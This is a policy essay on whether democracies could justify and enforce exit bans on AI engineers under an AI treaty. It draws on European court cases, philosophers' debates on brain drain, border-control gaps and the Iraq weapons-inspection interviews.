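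In *Aladzhov* (2011), the Court accepted that recovering tax could in principle serve public policy, but held that Bulgaria could not keep a company manager in the country because of an unpaid tax debt alone. In *Gaydarov* (2011), it held that a man's drug-trafficking conviction in Serbia did not automatically justify an exit ban. In *Byankov* (2012), it ruled against a Bulgarian ban over a private debt, partly because the law gave the debtor no way to have the ban reviewed once it had become final. Since even a criminal conviction does not automatically justify an exit ban, experience of training AI models cannot do so either.

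A judge's order against the engineer could still succeed. In *Gough v. Chief Constable of Derbyshire* (2002), when Britain was in the EU, the English Court of Appeal upheld orders that stopped two football supporters from travelling abroad during certain matches. The courts had evidence of the supporters' past behaviour, and the orders addressed violence at those matches. An engineer who had already broken a ban on restricted work and was about to do so again would be in a comparable position. If the engineer had a clean record, the government would have to rely on present conduct, such as recruiting colleagues for a prohibited project. A job offer alone would probably not be enough.

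## Whether democracies could defend and enforce exit controls

Even if a court ruled that an order keeping the engineer in Toronto was lawful, people could still dispute whether it was fair, whether officials could enforce it, and whether other governments would trust a democracy that used such orders.

### Brock and Blake on skilled emigrants

Philosophers have debated exit restrictions mainly because of doctors and nurses who leave poor countries. Ghana trained 250 nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration, according to *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock, 2016), which summarizes their book *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). Michael Blake and Gillian Brock, both liberal philosophers, find such losses troubling but disagree about whether a government may respond by delaying anyone's departure.

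Brock thinks a state may sometimes restrict graduates' emigration if it is poor but legitimate, tries in good faith to meet its citizens' needs, and has spent scarce public money on the graduates' training. Graduates who leave after this training make it harder for the state to do its duty to everyone else. She argues that the state may therefore offer a place at medical school on condition that the graduate later works at home for a short period, such as a year, or pays tax after emigrating. Students must know the terms before they accept, and the state may not hold anyone for more than a few years.

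Blake rejects even a brief delay. He thinks a state may govern the people in its territory but has no right to insist that they stay there, and that it is unfair to make a few people from poor countries bear the burden of a global injustice they did little to cause. Kolers notes in a review of *Debating Brain Drain* that Blake would not hold people even to a signed promise to stay. Blake allows one possible exception, for an extreme emergency in which holding people is absolutely necessary to achieve basic liberties, but he says a government should never announce that it is doing this. A democracy could not turn that exception into policy, because Article 12(3) of the ICCPR requires restrictions on leaving to be set out in a public law.

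Anna Stilz's view is closer to Brock's. Her chapter *Is There an Unqualified Right to Leave?* (2016) starts from Kant's idea that people have secure rights only because a legitimate state protects them. According to Straehle (2019), in *Migration in Political Theory*, Stilz therefore doubts that anyone can claim an unconditional right to leave such a state. Stilz thinks skilled emigrants may owe something to the institutions they leave behind.

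According to Sandelind's *Migration in Political Theory*, another review of the volume that contains the chapter, Stilz also holds that restricting people's options is bad mainly when they have already committed to them. Sandelind objects that closing off new options also influences what people come to value. Stilz's view is awkward for the engineer in Toronto. It gives someone who has accepted a job abroad a stronger claim to leave than someone who is merely curious, but a government would also use the accepted job as evidence to justify an exit ban.

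### Which arguments apply to dangerous technology

Much of Brock's case does not apply to AI engineers, because the feared harm is what they may do elsewhere rather than the loss of their work, as with doctors. A tax on emigrants could help train another nurse, but it could not undo the damage from a dangerous AI system. Canada is also not poor, and many AI engineers paid for their own training or studied in another country.

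Blake's main requirement is easier to meet for technology than for medicine. He thinks a state must give the people it coerces a reason they could accept, and that their usefulness to others is not such a reason. *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration* (Blake, 2016) gives the example of laws against assault, which protect even the people they restrain. An order that helped prevent a global catastrophe would protect the engineer too. But Blake also asks how a state can enforce a moral duty when people seriously disagree about whether it exists. Many engineers may think their work is safe, so they would not accept the government's reason.

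A closer model is the philosopher Kieran Oberman's *Emigration in a Time of Cholera* (2016), which treats exit restrictions as emergency measures comparable to quarantine. Its conditions of necessity, effectiveness and proportionality resemble the test in Article 12(3). If a restriction is meant to make people help others, the government must also show that they have a duty to help and a duty to stay in the country to do so.

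Those last two conditions matter less for the engineer, because the government would be trying to prevent harm, not demanding a service. It is easier to argue that people must not endanger others than that they must spend a year working for them. But the comparison with quarantine is imperfect. Unlike an infected person, an engineer is dangerous only if they choose to do the prohibited work. A medical test can show when an infected person is no longer a danger, but no test can show that an engineer will not do that work. An exit ban on an engineer is therefore closer to preventive detention, though much milder.

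A rich democracy also has fewer excuses than a poor one. Oberman does not require poor states to compensate the people they stop from leaving, because they may need the money more urgently elsewhere. He also notes that rich countries can use high pay to keep skilled workers. By that reasoning, Canada should first offer the engineer the kind of safer work that MIRI proposes, and pay compensation if it then imposes an exit ban.

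Exit bans may be a serious wrong even in a country like Canada. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, argues that it would be deeply wrong for Norway to lock its citizens in, even though Norway protects their basic rights, partly because being able to leave makes people less subject to those who rule them. Sharp accepts that the right is not absolute. He also notes that emigrating does not necessarily end a citizen's obligations, which supports foreign-work laws that apply to citizens abroad.

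Blake and Oberman also disagree about how much international law matters. Oberman criticises Blake for comparing exit restrictions with torture and slavery, because the ICCPR bans those absolutely but lets states restrict the right to leave. Blake replies that if international law really is on Oberman's side, "so much the worse for that law". Satisfying every condition in Article 12(3) would therefore not persuade Blake that a government's exit restrictions were justified.

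### Whether a contract makes a travel limit fair

Suppose a Canadian law required AI laboratories to make new staff sign a contract before seeing restricted methods. The staff would agree not to travel to states outside the treaty for a year after leaving the job. Brock's reasoning supports such a contract, because nobody is entitled to the job and anyone who dislikes the terms can turn the job down. Oberman thinks prior agreement makes a restriction more likely to be proportionate but is not essential, since health officials can quarantine patients without their consent.

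Blake's objection draws on ordinary contract law. Courts rarely force people to keep working for an employer they want to leave, and usually award money for the broken promise instead. On this view, a researcher who broke the travel clause might have to repay a bonus, but police should not stop the researcher at the airport. That seems right when the employer would lose only a commercial advantage, but less convincing if the researcher's work could cause a catastrophe, because no payment could make up for that.

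The fairness of the contract also depends on whether people could realistically refuse it. A graduate can turn down a frontier AI laboratory and work for a hospital software company, but someone who already has ten years in frontier AI when the clause is introduced may have to sign or give up their career, much like the Russian engineers who needed clearance to keep their jobs. Most of the experts a new treaty would affect are in this second position, because they acquired their skills before it existed. The government could pay them to accept the new terms and offer comparable work to those who refused, but it could not treat them as if they had agreed years earlier.

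Even a researcher who freely signs such a contract cannot consent for a spouse, and at 25 cannot know that a parent will fall ill abroad, as Arkady Bartik's father did. The contract would be fairer if it set a short maximum period, paid the researcher throughout and allowed urgent family visits. But a contract cannot justify an unnecessary travel limit, as the Strasbourg court held when it considered the Russian contracts.

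### Gaps at the border

The United States has no routine passport control for people who are leaving. Airlines send passenger details to the government before international flights, so officials could stop a listed researcher at an airport. But someone who drives to Canada or Mexico usually meets only the other country's officers, so often no American official checks that a departing citizen has the valid passport American law requires.

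Canada has no routine exit control either. The engineer in Toronto could drive to Buffalo, and Canada would learn of the crossing from American entry records, which the two governments share. By then the engineer might be at an airport in New York. Canada could ask American officers to refuse entry to people on its list, but those officers would have little power to turn away an engineer who was also an American citizen.

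The 29 European countries in the Schengen area generally have no checks at the borders between them. If German police watched for an engineer at Munich airport, the engineer could drive to Zurich and fly from there. Germany could cancel the engineer's passport and record it as invalid in the police database that Schengen countries share, so that Swiss officers would seize it. That would not stop an engineer who also had a Brazilian passport, because Germany cannot cancel another country's documents. A German judge could order the engineer to hand over both passports, but a Brazilian consulate might issue a replacement.

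Thousands of men left Ukraine illegally despite guarded borders and martial law, and a democracy at peace would probably guard its borders much less closely. An engineer who left illegally could still be prosecuted on returning, but a foreign-work control already allows that prosecution without border checks. An exit ban adds protection only if officials can stop people from leaving, and in Canada or the United States they would mostly do so at airports.

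### Leaving before the rule takes effect

Governments usually take months or years to negotiate a treaty, and democracies debate new laws in public. The engineers most determined to continue prohibited work would have the strongest reason to leave before an exit ban took effect. The ban might then mainly restrict people who did not intend to break the rules.

About 30,000 people fled East Germany in July 1961, many of them afraid that the government was about to close the border in Berlin, which it did on 13 August. They were also escaping a dictatorship, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how many Canadian engineers would leave, but it shows how quickly people can act on a rumour. Some Ukrainian families apparently also sent sons abroad before the exit ban could apply to them.

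The evidence from China is weaker. Bloomberg's suggestion that engineers might leave early in their careers was a prediction, not a count of departures. Manus moved to Singapore before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement for AI specialists, so its move is little evidence of how people respond to that rule.

A government could prevent a rush to leave by imposing the ban without warning. But the ban would then be harder to defend, because people could not have known the rule when they chose their work. A surprise ban on a whole profession would probably also cover many people the government had no evidence against. An emergency order against one engineer would avoid that problem, but officials would need to learn of the engineer's plans in time.

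### The charge of hypocrisy

Democracies have long criticised other governments for refusing to let people leave, and the United States wrote that criticism into its trade law with the Jackson-Vanik amendment. If Canada or the United States stopped its AI experts from leaving, China could cite the decision whenever anyone criticised its travel controls. Blake similarly argues that if liberal states accept a general power to hold citizens, they will encourage governments that treat their people as a resource. He also doubts that decent governments would always use the power decently.

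Supporters of a narrow rule can reply that it differs from the restrictions democracies have condemned. A judge's six-month order, based on evidence about one person's plans and open to appeal, avoids the main faults of the Soviet refusals and of Russia's later travel ban. Oberman's approach supports this reply because he judges the restriction itself, not just the type of government that imposes it. He would accept an exit restriction even from an undemocratic government if it met all his conditions.

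A democracy that relied on this argument would have to apply it to its rivals too. It could no longer object to every Chinese exit ban on an engineer, only to those that lacked evidence, reasons, a time limit or a fair appeal. The argument would not justify a ban on a whole profession. It is also hard to reconcile with the American regulation that lets officials stop foreigners from leaving because of their technical knowledge, so the United States would be more convincing if it repealed that rule before defending a narrower one.

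Treaty partners would worry that a democracy might promise to keep its experts at home and then fail to do so. Chinese officials would know that an American judge could lift an exit ban and that a researcher could drive to Canada. The American government could publish the number of exit bans, the reasons for them and known cases of evasion, which would help partners and critics judge the system. The United States and the United Kingdom could also start letting individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. But a narrow system would produce few bans, and partners would learn more about compliance from inspecting chips and laboratories than from counting people stopped at airports.

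### Keeping researchers by other means

Some writers think democracies should compete for AI experts instead of confining them. Alexander Yen, a doctoral researcher in international relations, makes this case in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published in 2026 in Australian Outlook, the magazine of the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Yen argues that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became scientific centres partly because talented people could come and leave freely. An exit ban could therefore deter researchers a country has not yet recruited. Yen warns scientists that returning to China may mean losing the freedom to leave, and an Indian engineer considering a job in Toronto would have the same concern if Canada adopted exit bans.

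Yen recommends more public research funding, fewer bureaucratic and security obstacles to movement, and perhaps a special visa for AI experts moving between Australia, Britain and the United States. When the government pays for someone's training, it could ask for a cooling-off period, repayment if the person leaves, or reports on later jobs. Yen also wants institutions to consider the risk of someone leaving when they decide whether to give that person access to advanced models, computing power or private data.

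The article describes two scientists who moved to China. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard scientist convicted in a case over his concealed ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he lacked at Harvard. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a generously funded institute in Beijing. In America his ideas had been marginal and his background had attracted suspicion. These examples suggest that money and respect influence where scientists go, but two cases are too few to show how much. Yen knew of no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western AI companies to Chinese ones, so the problem may be small so far.

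Yen's plan is meant to help open societies win a technological competition, and it would work less well under a treaty that stopped the competition. Canada could offer the engineer a good salary for safer research but not the chance to build the world's most powerful AI system, so the people who most want that chance would be the hardest to keep. Assessing flight risk could also cause harm if managers used nationality as a proxy for it. Yen opposes this but does not explain how an institution could identify the risk reliably.

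### Why inspectors need researchers who can leave

Exit bans could also make a treaty harder to verify. If a government secretly broke the treaty, the researchers doing the work would be the best witnesses, but they might be afraid to speak while they and their families remained within its reach. Mordechai Vanunu told the Sunday Times about Israel's nuclear weapons program after he had left the country. He did not expose a treaty breach, since Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but an inspector looking for a secret AI project would want a witness like him.

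A researcher could report a violation by encrypted message, and an engineer could send a secret abroad the same way. A stolen design is equally useful wherever the sender lives, but inspectors usually need to question a witness, check the answers and ask more questions. A witness who is safely abroad can answer more freely.

The UN Security Council tried to solve this problem in Iraq. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 let inspectors interview anyone they chose, inside or outside the country, without Iraqi officials present, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, worried that taking people abroad might require inspectors to take out large families and then hold them "perhaps indefinitely", according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war.

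In December 2002 an Iraqi official said the government would not threaten scientists who preferred to speak abroad (PBS, 2002). The next month, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), a Military.com article citing the Washington Post, said Iraq would not let inspectors take its weapons scientists out of the country. Inspectors also had difficulty arranging private interviews inside Iraq. At one point UNMOVIC had asked to see 13 people privately without success, and UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* describes two who insisted on having a witness present. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says the government reportedly discouraged private interviews until mid-February 2003.

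UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled nuclear inspections, questioned 17 people, but only two agreed to speak alone and without a recording. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly", according to the Iraq Inquiry. The nuclear agency had also agreed arrangements for such interviews before the inspections stopped. But the inspectors left on 18 March and the war began the next day, so they apparently had little or no chance to hold interviews abroad.

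Private interviews inside Iraq were a poor substitute for interviews abroad. Blix told the Council in June that the "totalitarian regime" had cast doubt on the credibility of every interview (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003). This doubt also hurt Iraq. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and scientists who truthfully said the weapons no longer existed would have been easier to believe if they had said so abroad, with their families safe. A government that complies with a treaty therefore has its own reason to let its experts leave.

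An AI treaty would need to make such interviews routine before a crisis began. If only researchers with something to report travelled to meet inspectors, their government could easily identify them. Inspectors could instead interview randomly chosen researchers abroad every year, with relatives allowed to come and asylum available to anyone who asked for it. Some would use the trip to emigrate, and a few might take dangerous skills with them. A member state that banned its whole AI profession from leaving would have to make exceptions to allow these interviews. A state that restricted only a few people by court order could let nearly all potential witnesses go. It would still have to let inspectors question those few, because a dishonest government could use such an order to silence someone.
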